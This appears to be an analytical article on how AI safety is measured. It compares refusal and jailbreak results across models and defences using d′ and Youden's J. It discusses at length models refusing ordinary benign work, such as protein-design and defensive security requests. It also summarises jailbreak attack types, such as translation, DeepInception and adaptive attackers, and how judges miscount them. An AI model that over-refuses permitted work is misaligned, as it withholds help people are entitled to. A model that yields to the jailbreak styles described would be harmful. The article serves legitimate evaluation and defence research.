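Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on protein-design tasks in May 2026. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, keeping the task the same within each set and changing only the target. In one set, the targets were a human protein, a protein from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and a bacterial toxin. They labelled the three versions benign, borderline and dual-use (research that could also help someone do harm). Each model answered every prompt five times, and three other models judged the replies.

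The overall refusal rate ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The researchers argue that this rate is a poor guide to safety and instead rank the models by Youden's J, which they calculate as the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard calculates J from a separate set of 15 prompts written to be clearly dangerous. The next table compares the two versions of J for six of the models.

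| | Overall refusal | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use prompts | J, clearly dangerous prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
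| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |

Kimi K2.6 refuses the most but barely distinguishes the dual-use prompts from the benign ones. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh for refusals but first on J. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very poorly on one version of J and close to the best on the other, even though both versions use the same replies to benign prompts. It refuses 96% of the clearly dangerous prompts but answers most dual-use ones, which still describe legitimate research. Whether those answers are errors depends on policy and can't be determined from J or d′.

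J also changes with the threshold, so Grok's first place on J does not prove that it discriminates best. With the loglinear correction, Opus 4.6 has a d′ of about 3.3 on the dual-use prompts, compared with 2.8 for Grok. If its threshold were raised until it refused only 3% of benign prompts, as Grok does, Opus 4.6 would still refuse about 92% of dual-use ones by this estimate. But Opus 4.6 refused every dual-use prompt, so its d′ is very uncertain. If its true hit rate were 98.4%, the lower end of the confidence interval, it would refuse only 76% of dual-use prompts at the raised threshold, compared with Grok's 82%, so the data do not show which model better distinguishes dual-use from benign prompts.

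The step from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of a model refusing more without detecting more. Refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6% while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%, so J fell by 65%. By majority vote over the five trials, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused.

A threshold change with no loss of discrimination would have produced the same fall, because Opus 4.6 had no room to improve on the dual-use prompts. The borderline prompts are more informative because neither model refused all of them. Refusals of borderline prompts rose from 91.5% to 96.2%, and the d′ between borderline and benign prompts fell from 1.80 to 1.05. The formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would have refused 99.4% of borderline prompts at Opus 4.7's false refusal rate.

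On this evidence, Opus 4.7 separated the two groups less well. However, every borderline prompt that either model answered was a request to write an analysis script, and the benchmark has only five of those. The evidence for a decline is therefore weak, but there is no sign of an improvement.

The change may have been in a filter rather than the model. Judges labelled 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's four models as citing safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter using a few standard messages. RefusalBench tests the whole service customers reach, so a stricter guard classifier would raise the refusal rate even if the model behind it were unchanged.

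### Claude Opus 5 and its predecessor

Anthropic's system cards give enough figures for an outsider to attempt the same analysis. The card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports results for that model and Opus 4.8 on harmful and benign requests in the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested the models through its developer API without a system prompt, and also with the system prompt of its consumer product, Claude.ai. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates.

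| | Harmless replies to harmful requests | Benign requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, API | 97.46% | 0.35% | 4.65 | 0.37 |
| Opus 5, API | 96.34% | 0.09% | 4.91 | 0.66 |
| Opus 4.8, Claude.ai | 98.79% | 0.55% | 4.80 | 0.14 |
| Opus 5, Claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% | 4.78 | 0.21 |

On the API, Opus 5 gave harmless replies to slightly fewer harmful requests than Opus 4.8 did, but it also refused only about a quarter as many benign requests. Its threshold had moved towards answering, and its d′ was higher. If Opus 5 refused benign requests as often as Opus 4.8 did, the formula predicts that it would give harmless replies to 98.7% of harmful requests, slightly more than the 97.5% that Opus 4.8 achieved.

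If the margins of error in the card are 95% intervals, the difference in d′ is 0.26 ± 0.08. Rounding of the published rates adds at most about 0.02. The result depends more on the assumption of equal variances, because the formula extrapolates far into the tails of both distributions. If the slope of the ROC curve were 0.38, both models would lie on the same curve and Opus 5 would have no advantage. That is lower than the slopes Cacioli found for factual questions, which were all about 0.5 or higher, but nobody has published the slope for these requests.

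On Claude.ai the difference in d′ is −0.02 ± 0.09, so there is no detectable change in discrimination. Opus 5 just has a slightly lower threshold for answering.

The card also includes the figures needed to check the Claude.ai system prompt. Anthropic credits the prompt's safety instructions with improving how the model handles harmful requests. With the prompt, Opus 5's harmless rate rises from 96.3% to 98.5%, but its refusals of benign requests also rise, from 0.09% to 0.47%. Using the formula, the estimated harmless rate without a system prompt is 99.0% at that higher refusal rate, so by this estimate no gain remains after adjusting for refusals.

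The result differs for Opus 4.8, whose harmless rate rises by 1.3 points with the system prompt. About half a point of that gain remains after accounting for refusals of benign requests. The comparison is imperfect for both models because the API figures combine replies written with and without reasoning first, while Opus 5 on Claude.ai always reasons first.

Very low error rates limit what anyone can calculate from these tables. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign requests on the API, with a margin of 0.01 percentage points. Rounding alone means d′ could be anywhere from 5.5 to 5.8, and the margin includes a rate of zero, for which d′ is infinite. On child safety, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 gave harmless replies to every harmful request, so that test cannot show a gain in detection. Harder requests would leave more room for differences, and Anthropic included an experimental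 set of them in its system card for Opus 4.6.

Customers may still meet refusals often when a system card reports a low false refusal rate. Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% of benign requests in Anthropic's API test but 57% of the benign protein-design prompts on the RefusalBench leaderboard. The prompts and judges differ, and protein design is a sensitive field. Anthropic also ran its tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, whereas RefusalBench sent requests through the live service.

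Opus 5's harmless rate fell, but Anthropic reported a gain between two of its 2025 models. *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives Opus 4.1 a harmless rate of 98.76%, and its successor, Opus 4.5, reached 99.78%. Refusals of benign requests also rose, from 0.13% to 0.23%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*. At the higher false refusal rate, Opus 4.1 would have reached an estimated 99.2%, so roughly half of the one-point gain remains. This estimate is rough because the two harmless rates come from different cards and Anthropic updates its tests between releases.

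The drift towards answering seems to have continued since Opus 5. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests but gave undesirable replies to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent models. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower harmless rate than Opus 5. On agentic security tasks, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use requests more often than any other model compared, and it refused malicious ones least often. A higher threshold for refusing would produce this pattern, though the model's ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones may also have changed.

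### Improving on both errors at once

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, complying with fewer harmful requests and refusing fewer benign ones. The test used challenging requests from real use and human red teaming. This is a stronger claim than a higher harmless rate, because if both kinds of error fall on the same test, discrimination must have improved, even if the distributions are not normal or their variances are unequal.

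The Opus 5 results needed a formula because they lack this property, but another comparison in the same Anthropic tables has it. On the API, Fable 5 gave harmless replies more often than Opus 5 (96.94% against 96.34%) and refused fewer benign requests (0.01% against 0.09%). With the Claude.ai system prompt, however, the two models were practically level.

OpenAI's overview gives no rates for Astra's improvement, so readers can't tell how large it is or whether each half exceeds chance variation. The choice of requests could also exaggerate the improvement. Red teamers usually keep the prompts that work against the model they are attacking. If many of the test prompts came from successful attacks on Sol, the test would make Sol look worse than it is on unsafe requests, and any new model would tend to do better. Choosing benign requests that Sol had mistakenly refused would have the same effect.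 New requests chosen without using either model's responses would be a fairer test.

Astra also has something close to an adjustable threshold, because OpenAI trained it to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. Running the same requests at both settings would give two operating points for one model, which could be used to estimate the slope that the reanalysis of Opus 5 had to assume. But the stricter setting also covers a broader range of dual-use risks, so it may change what the model treats as harmful as well as how readily it refuses.

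### Partial help and safe completion

OpenAI's claim concerns "safely completing" unsafe requests, which means giving whatever help the model can without enabling the harm. Someone who asks how to pick the lock of a neighbour's house might get a general explanation of how locks work, or advice on what to do when locked out. This is often better for users than a flat refusal, but it does not fit a calculation that counts every reply as either a refusal or an answer.

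Anthropic's scoring criteria can inflate d′. A reply to a harmful request counts as harmless if it does not facilitate the harm, so a safe redirection earns the same credit as a refusal. A reply to a benign request counts as an over-refusal only if the model declines to engage. A program that replied to every request with a few sentences of general safety advice on the topic would facilitate no harm, and a judge might well decide that it never declined to engage. It would then score nearly 100% on harmlessness and nearly 0% on over-refusal, giving it a very large d′ even though it treated every request alike. The d′ values for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 may partly reflect this effect, so the differences between them are more useful than their absolute size.

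Gupta and Tanwisuth made the opposite choice. They counted only explicit refusals, so a model that answered a harmful request with safe advice or a clarifying question was recorded as failing to refuse. Across the full experiment, which also tested conflicting instructions, the judge labelled about a third of replies as requests for clarification and only 15–17% as refusals. A system prompt that encouraged safe alternatives could therefore appear to make models worse at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones, even if it made their replies safer.

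Weidener and colleagues used a five-level scale, which includes *partial compliance* for replies that do the task but leave out important parts. They found that nine of 18 models often hedged in this way on dual-use prompts while still helping. How an analyst counts these replies changes the result:

| 18 models together, without Nemotron 3 Super 120B | Benign | Dual-use | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 20.0% | 41.8% | 0.63 |
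| Refusals and partial compliance | 38.0% | 55.3% | 0.44 |

Treating partial compliance as a weaker form of refusal makes the second row a second operating point. The combined figures mix models that refuse almost everything with models that refuse almost nothing, so neither value of d′ describes a real model. The same calculation for one model at a time could help estimate that model's slope, but only if hedging reflected a middling level of apparent risk. A model that hedged because it did not know the answer would distort the result.

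A better test of safe completion would judge every reply, whatever the request, on whether it gave meaningful help towards harm and whether it met the user's legitimate need. A program that always gives general safety advice would do well on the first criterion and badly on the second. An analyst could compare how much legitimate help two models give at the same rate of harmful help, which keeps the logic of the original comparison without requiring a refusal.

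### Training for better discrimination

Penalising a model for harmful answers trains it to refuse more, and penalising it for false refusals trains it to answer more. Either penalty can work just by moving the model's threshold for refusing. The model gets better at distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones only if training changes how risky it rates them relative to each other.

RefusalBench contains examples of mistakes that no change of threshold could fix. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of benign prompts but only 51.9% of borderline ones. Anthropic's four models together refused 83.6% of benign requests to design enzymes, all involving ordinary human proteins, but only 35% of borderline requests to write analysis scripts. Anthropic may have good reasons to treat scripts as less dangerous, but if the aim is to refuse according to the risk of the target, these refusal rates are in the wrong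 order. A stricter threshold would refuse more of the harmless enzyme work, and a looser one would let through more of the borderline scripts.

Wording can also make a model rank requests incorrectly by harmfulness. *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 real examples from a student network-defence competition. Models refused legitimate defensive requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral language. If a model reacts to the words in a request instead of its purpose, changing the refusal threshold will not stop it from confusing defenders with attackers.

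Contrastive refinement trains against this kind of mistake by giving the model harmful requests alongside harmless ones that look similar, and teaching it to represent or treat the two groups differently. Suppose a harmless question about killing a Python process has an apparent risk of 1.4 and a disguised request for a weapon has 1.2. A threshold between the two gets both wrong, a lower one refuses both, and a higher one answers both. The model can get both right only if training reverses their order, so examples like these push it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better rather than just shift its threshold.

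Success on the training pairs would not be enough to show that the method works, because the model could have learned incidental features of the pairs. For example, the harmless versions might tend to be longer or mention a profession, and attackers could copy those features. The developer should test the model before and after training on new pairs from a different source, using the same judge, and report both error rates. If false refusals fall while the model still refuses as many harmful requests, the training has improved discrimination on that test. If harmful compliance rises as false refusals fall, the developer would need to compare the two versions at the same false refusal rate before claiming that training did more than change the threshold.

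## Jailbreak resistance gains checked against false refusals

An attack success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets as well as on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out its common definition. The attacker gets up to K tries at each harmful request, and the request counts as a success if the judge accepts at least one reply. The rate is therefore a share of requests, not of replies, and it rises with K. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

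P(success within K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a probability p of 1% of succeeding, an attacker who gets 90 tries succeeds on about 60% of requests. A defence that halved p would reduce that to 36%. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, an old open model, on 50 harmful requests. In a baseline run without any jailbreak, a judge with a rubric found no successful replies. When they drew 100 replies to each request, the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Two attack success rates are comparable only if the attackers had the same number of tries.

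A defence can lower the jailbreak success rate without getting better at recognising harm. It can make the model refuse more requests of every kind, or damage every reply so that a jailbroken model still answers but the answer is useless. The measured rate can also fall if the developer tests the defence on attacks selected for beating an older model, a bias that might also have exaggerated Astra's Pareto improvement. Counting refusals of benign requests does not reveal damaged replies, so the tester also has to score the quality of the benign answers.

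Subtracting the attack success rate from 100% gives a hit rate, which goes into the same formulas as before. This counts every failed attack as a refusal, even when the model complied but produced nonsense.

### What the judge accepts as success

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results in three ways. One judge looked for stock refusal phrases and counted a success if it found none. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences between replies. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, that followed the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a rubric from 2024. Its formula is

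score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

Here r is 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and so does any other reply rated 1 on both scales. Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success, so the two ratings had to add up to at least 7.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
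|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation is the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a reply is an *empty jailbreak*, meaning that it doesn't refuse but gives the attacker nothing useful.

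With empty jailbreaks, the choice of judge can create or erase a gain. Suppose a defence taught these models to begin their useless translations with "I'm sorry". The success rate under the keyword judge would fall from 96% to nearly zero, although by the rubric there was almost no harm to prevent. If another defence turned detailed harmful answers into gibberish, there would be a large gain under the rubric but none under the keyword judge.

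The DeepInception results show that the rubric is not always the strictest judge. Nobody checked these particular judges against human labels, and StrongREJECT's original accuracy checks used a different evaluator model, so the 2.7% could be somewhat off. Still, the 31 translated requests leave little doubt that 96% is far too high.

Safety-trained models used as judges cause another problem, because they sometimes refuse to judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, got a refusal instead of a score for 240 of 8,003 replies. Most of these 240 replies came from successful attacks, and a second judge from another developer counted 167 of them as harmful. Recording the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for most of the defences tested.

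The error would have varied between defences. In the main test of the guard model, the judge never refused, because the guard had already blocked nearly everything. Attack success would have dropped from 74% to 66% for the undefended model but stayed at 3% with the guard, so the guard would have appeared to help less than it did. A weaker defence might instead have appeared to help more than it did, if the replies it let through were the ones offensive enough to make the judge refuse.

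One of the two authors also labelled 618 replies, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the judges' verdicts. The author counted 494 successful attacks, compared with the judges' 402. Using the author's labels raised the attack success rate by at most 6 percentage points for any safeguard. Judging errors of that size could easily account for a gain of 5 points, though not for a fall from 74% to 3%.

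### Comparing guards at the same false refusal rate

A guard classifier gives each request or reply a score, so an analyst can compare two guards without assuming that scores are normally distributed. The analyst runs both on the same benign requests, sets each cutoff so that the guard blocks, say, 1% of them, and then attacks both systems at those cutoffs with the same judge and number of tries. The guard with the lower attack success rate discriminates better at that false refusal rate, at least for those attacks.

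The measured false refusal rate also depends on which benign requests are tested. Alotaibi and Ahmed set several of their safeguards to block 1% of 805 general instructions. One was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. With the probe, the system failed to answer 26% of JailbreakBench's benign requests, which cover the same topics as its harmful ones. The model alone failed to answer 8%. A developer who relied on the 1% rate set on general instructions would have badly underestimated how often the system refuses sensitive but legitimate questions.

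In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), Wang, Hughes and colleagues tried to stop models from doing just one thing, helping someone make a bomb. For each classifier, they found the cutoff that would block every successful jailbreak they had discovered, then measured the share of ordinary requests it would refuse at that cutoff. If the share exceeded 5%, they counted the defence as breached. The method is still useful, though the models are long out of date.

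Their own classifier caught 320 of 321 known jailbreaks (99.7%) and refused only 0.12% of ordinary requests at its normal setting, which is excellent by most measures. But it gave a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score, so the only stricter setting was to refuse everything, and blocking the last jailbreak would have meant refusing every ordinary request too. Another classifier, based on GPT-4o, could stop three kinds of attack while refusing at most 0.24% of ordinary requests, but stopping a fourth meant refusing all of them.

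This measure suits a danger so serious that one reusable jailbreak is a disaster. But it is a harsh way to compare guards, because the result depends entirely on the one jailbreak that the classifier scored as least harmful. The result can also only get worse as people search for longer, so comparing two guards is fair only if the attackers worked equally hard on both.

Wang and colleagues also trained three versions of GPT-3.5 to refuse jailbreaks, with attack examples making up 11%, 15% and 16% of the training data. More attack examples generally led to more refusals of both kinds, but did not protect the model evenly against different attacks. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 97% to 51% and then to 0%. For a hand-written prompt, the success rate rose from 10% to 50% and then to 60%, although the rise might be due to chance because so few replies were graded.

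### Seven safeguards and their cost

Developers often put several safeguards around one model, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven, separately and together, on Vicuna 7B. They chose an old model with weak refusals because a test in which no attack succeeds can't distinguish between defences. They attacked it with 100 harmful requests, three times each, and the attacker knew which safeguard was in place. The next table gives the results for the safeguards that had the largest effect on either successful attacks or false refusals.

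| | Attack success | Benign refused, JailbreakBench | Benign refused, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 8% | 16% |
| System prompt urging refusal | 75% | 39% | 86% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 20% | 31% |
| Guard model | 3% | 26% | 35% |
| All seven together | 2% | 83% | 99.5% |

The 95% interval for the undefended model's attack success rate is 69% to 79%. Of the six safeguards other than the guard model, five had rates within that interval, so there is no sign that they stopped any attacks. The system prompt was worse than no safeguard, because it left attack success unchanged and made the model refuse 39% of benign requests on JailbreakBench.

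The guard model improves jailbreak resistance even after accounting for its false refusals. The undefended model has a d′ of 0.76. If it were strict enough to refuse 26% of benign requests, as the guarded system does, the formula predicts that it would stop about 55% of attacks. The guarded system stopped 97%, so about 42 points of its 71-point gain remain after this adjustment.

Even that estimate probably overstates how many attacks the undefended model would stop if it were simply made stricter. The system prompt was an actual attempt to make Vicuna stricter. At its false refusal rate of 39%, the formula predicts that it would stop 69% of attacks, but it stopped only 25%. The attacker searches for prompts that work, and the search probably finds ones whose apparent risk is well below the refusal threshold, so a modest change of threshold doesn't stop them. The formula assumes a fixed,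 bell-shaped spread of apparent risk, and an attacker who adapts can break that assumption.

This makes the vote over altered copies hard to classify. It cut attack success by 9 points, more than chance would explain, but benign refusals rose from 8% to 20%. By the formula, the undefended model would stop 47% of attacks if it also refused 20% of benign requests. The safeguard stopped only 35%, so by this estimate its whole gain is a threshold effect. However, the safeguard allowed fewer successful attacks and fewer benign refusals than the system prompt, which is the only measured example of Vicuna with a lower threshold. Running other strict versions of Vicuna against the same attacks would settle the question better than any formula.

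Adding the six other safeguards to the guard model gave almost no further protection. Attack success fell from 3% to 2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while refusals of benign requests rose from 26% to 83%. Of the 100 benign requests in JailbreakBench, the combined system refused 23 that no safeguard refused on its own. It answered only 2 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test on Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the full set stopped every attack but also refused every benign request, the same result as a program that always refuses.

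The guard's low attack success rate also depended on the attack. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time. Another safeguard, which blocks improbable text, stopped all 100 prompts from one class of attack and none from another. The probe separated plain harmful requests from benign ones with an ROC area of 0.93, yet it blocked none of the 100 prompts that the main attack had optimised against it. Good discrimination on plain requests is therefore weak evidence of jailbreak resistance.

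### Two recent defences that report both errors

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, describe a defence that monitors how widely a model spreads its attention over the text while writing. When that spread grows unusually large for the prompt, the defence scales back part of the model's internal processing. They tested it against seven kinds of jailbreak and measured false refusals on XSTest and a similar set, OKTest.

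| | Jailbreaks stopped | Benign refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 38.1% | 5.6% | 1.3 |
| With TERM | 97.0% | 1.4% | 4.1 |
| TERM without accumulating its signal over time | 94.0% | 83.4% | 0.6 |
| TERM without comparing attention to the prompt's own level | 93.7% | 77.8% | 0.8 |

The full method reduced both successful jailbreaks and false refusals on the same test, so no formula is needed to confirm the gain. The two incomplete versions each stopped about 94% of jailbreaks and would have looked almost as good as the full method in a paper that reported only attack success. But both separate harmful from benign requests less well than the undefended model does.

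Dang and colleagues rank defences by Youden's J, which can rise even when d′ falls. On Qwen3 14B, TERM raised the share of jailbreaks stopped from 72.7% to 79.1% and false refusals from 2.9% to 7.4%. J rose by 1.9 points, but d′ fell from 2.50 to 2.26. With its d′ held constant, the undefended model would stop about 85% of jailbreaks at the higher false refusal rate, so adjusting for false refusals eliminates TERM's gain. On Gemma 3 4B, both rates also rose, but about 14 points of a 21-point gain remain after the same adjustment.

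These d′ values are rough because they come from rates averaged over different attacks. A more serious weakness is that nobody attacked TERM with knowledge of how it works. Dang and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, but the system prompt for Vicuna shows that a defence may help little once an attacker adapts.

Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, used a simpler defence that inserts punctuation marks into every prompt at positions chosen by an automated search. They tested it on 33 open models and scored each reply from 0 to 10 for how fully it answered the request, so a high score is good only if the request is benign.

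| | Harmful requests | Benign requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.65 | 8.62 | 1.97 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 8.35 | 3.87 |
| RA-LLM, a rival that randomly drops words | 5.52 | 8.28 | 2.76 |
| System prompt putting safety first | 5.98 | 5.70 | −0.28 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 1.10 | −0.20 |

Llama Guard, a widely used guard model, has by far the best result in the first column, but it also blocked nearly all the benign questions (second column). Reš and colleagues warn that their cutoff or implementation may be responsible, and something probably went wrong, since the benign questions were ordinary ones from the website Quora. AlcaTRAz beat RA-LLM on both kinds of request, so that comparison doesn't depend on how much weight each error gets.

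AlcaTRAz could work partly by damaging replies. The share of harmful requests scoring 0 to 2 rose from 6% to 50%, but the scale puts both refusals and irrelevant answers at the bottom, so an irrelevant answer caused by stray punctuation would count as safe. The benign scores measure answer quality and fell by only 0.27 points, which is reassuring for short questions. But jailbreaks are often long and elaborate, and the researchers did not test long or structured benign prompts, or code, where extra punctuation could do much more harm.

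The search that designed AlcaTRAz used the same judge as the final test. The prompts were different, but the search may have found punctuation that scores well with this particular judge. Reš and colleagues tested only fixed attacks and make no claim about attackers who know the defence.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published both error rates for the classifiers it uses to guard Claude. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in automated tests of the first version, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals of real traffic on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not a significant increase but would mean 3,800 more refusals per million requests. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* nevertheless treats the extra refusals as a burden on users.

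A lower threshold alone could hardly have produced that result. If Claude without classifiers refused 1% of ordinary traffic, the formula predicts that making it strict enough to stop 95.6% of the jailbreaks would have raised that rate to about two-thirds. The actual increase was less than half a percentage point, so a lower threshold would leave most of the gain unexplained even if the formula is badly wrong for jailbreaks.

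The 2026 version uses less compute and refuses less often. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of human and other red teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's. These results can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.38-point increase in refusals and 4.4% attack success rate. The 0.05% is a rate rather than an increase and may come from different traffic, and the red teaming result shows only that no attack worked on all eight questions, not how often attacks succeeded. Anthropic could compare the versions directly by setting both to refuse 0.05% of the same traffic and running the same attacks on each.

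The new design plausibly explains the better discrimination. A probe that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The probe can therefore have a low threshold without annoying many users. If it flagged 5% of harmless exchanges and the second classifier wrongly blocked 1% of those, the system would refuse only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's combined system, any single safeguard could block a request, so false refusals accumulated.

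Production traffic is still an easy test of false refusals, because most of it is unrelated to the forbidden subjects. If 1 request in 1,000 were a legitimate question close to one of those subjects, a guard could refuse half of these questions and still have a false refusal rate of 0.05%.

### OpenAI's jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra

Refusals on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a rise too large to be chance. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals of 53.9–64.1% for Sol and 88.4–94.4% for Astra. Astra's lead is even larger in the card's similar tests on biology and violence. The next table adds GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that OpenAI released later in September.

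| Jailbreaks refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |

The older models were at a disadvantage because OpenAI had instructed attacker models to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI says low refusal rates are expected for those models. Suppose two equally resistant models each refuse a random half of all jailbreaks. If a tester keeps only the prompts that get past the older model, the older model refuses 0% of them and the newer one refuses 50%. The real selection was clearly less extreme, at least for cyber, where Sol refused 59%. But some unknown part of Astra's lead comes from the choice of prompts.

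Selection against Sol doesn't explain why Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts, but training on similar attacks might. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in Astra's training, which is a good check, but it published only the combined score, so Astra could have refused 100% of the familiar half and 83% of the unfamiliar half. Astra also did better than earlier models in a separate test, which used attackers that adapt over several turns and that OpenAI had also kept out of training. Its resistance therefore probably extends beyond the attacks it trained on.

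Luna refused 87.5% of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 79.8% for GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model in the same family. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones, which would be a threshold effect. The tests contain no benign requests, so without this note readers might have concluded that Luna was better at distinguishing harmful requests.

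The system card does contain benign controls for biology, though on different prompts. One set of results comes from OpenAI, which tested the model alone, and the other from SecureBio, a non-profit that tested it with its safeguards. The last column gives an estimate of how Sol would have done at Astra's false refusal rate.

| | Harmful handled safely, Sol → Astra | Benign refused, Sol → Astra | Sol at Astra's benign rate |
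|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe | 94.3% → 99.8% | 1.1% → 2.2% | 96.8% |
| OpenAI, dual-use | 91.1% → 97.0% | 1.1% → 2.2% | 94.8% |
| SecureBio | 66.2% → 82.9% | 1.0% → 4.7% | 85.7% |

Astra refused more benign biology requests than Sol in both tests, so the overall Pareto improvement that OpenAI reports does not extend to biology. In OpenAI's test, about 3 points of the 5.5-point gain on severe requests remain after adjustment, and about 2 points of the 6-point gain on dual-use requests. None of the 17-point gain in SecureBio's test remains. SecureBio's figure for Sol's benign requests is a rounded 99%, so the estimate in the last column could be anywhere from 82% to 91%, and at best about 1 point of the gain would remain.

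The two test results are compatible, since Astra itself may separate harmful from benign biology requests better than Sol while the safeguards around it have become stricter. Without the number of prompts in each test, outsiders can't tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

For cyber, the closest thing to a benign control is a set of defensive tasks. Under default safeguards, Sol completed 5% and Astra 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a vulnerability is real. Both rates are so low that we can infer little from them about whether the threshold moved. A few days before the launch, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately wanted and might block legitimate work. That is consistent with a lower threshold, but the warning was about the whole system, while the jailbreak test measured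 only the model.

A suitable control would have the same attacker models rewrite harmless security questions in the style of the jailbreaks. Suppose Sol refused 2% of these. If Astra also refused 2%, the full 32.5-point gain would remain. If Astra refused 5%, Sol adjusted to the same refusal rate would stop an estimated 74% of the jailbreaks, reducing the gain to nearly 18 points. If Astra refused 18%, there would be no gain. All three outcomes are compatible with what OpenAI has published about this test.

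Rewriting the harmless questions in the style of a jailbreak matters because a model can learn to refuse that style instead of the jailbreak's purpose, and plain questions would not reveal this. Refusing on style alone would rarely affect ordinary users, since few of them write that way, but the protection might disappear as soon as attackers changed their style.

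## Truthfulness gains checked against the answer rate

Factual benchmarks usually include no benign requests that would reveal extra caution. When a model states fewer falsehoods by answering fewer questions, it also loses any correct answers it could have given to the questions it skipped. An analyst therefore needs the shares of questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer.

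### Answer rate, risk and random withholding

If C, W and A are the correct, wrong and abstained shares, then

answer rate = C + W

accuracy when answering = C/(C + W)

risk = W/(C + W)

Risk is the error rate among attempted answers, and many papers call the answer rate *coverage*.

Suppose a model answers all 100 questions in a test and gets 60 right. If it withholds half of its answers at random, it should keep about 30 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. The number of wrong answers falls from 40 to 20, but the risk, meaning the share of given answers that are wrong, is still 40%. If it instead withholds its 50 lowest-confidence answers, it might keep 45 correct and 5 wrong, a risk of 10%.

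Random withholding is a useful baseline because it requires no judgement about which answers to withhold. The analyst calculates it by multiplying the old model's correct and wrong shares by the ratio of the new answer rate to the old one. A new model that does no better than this baseline has improved only by answering less often.

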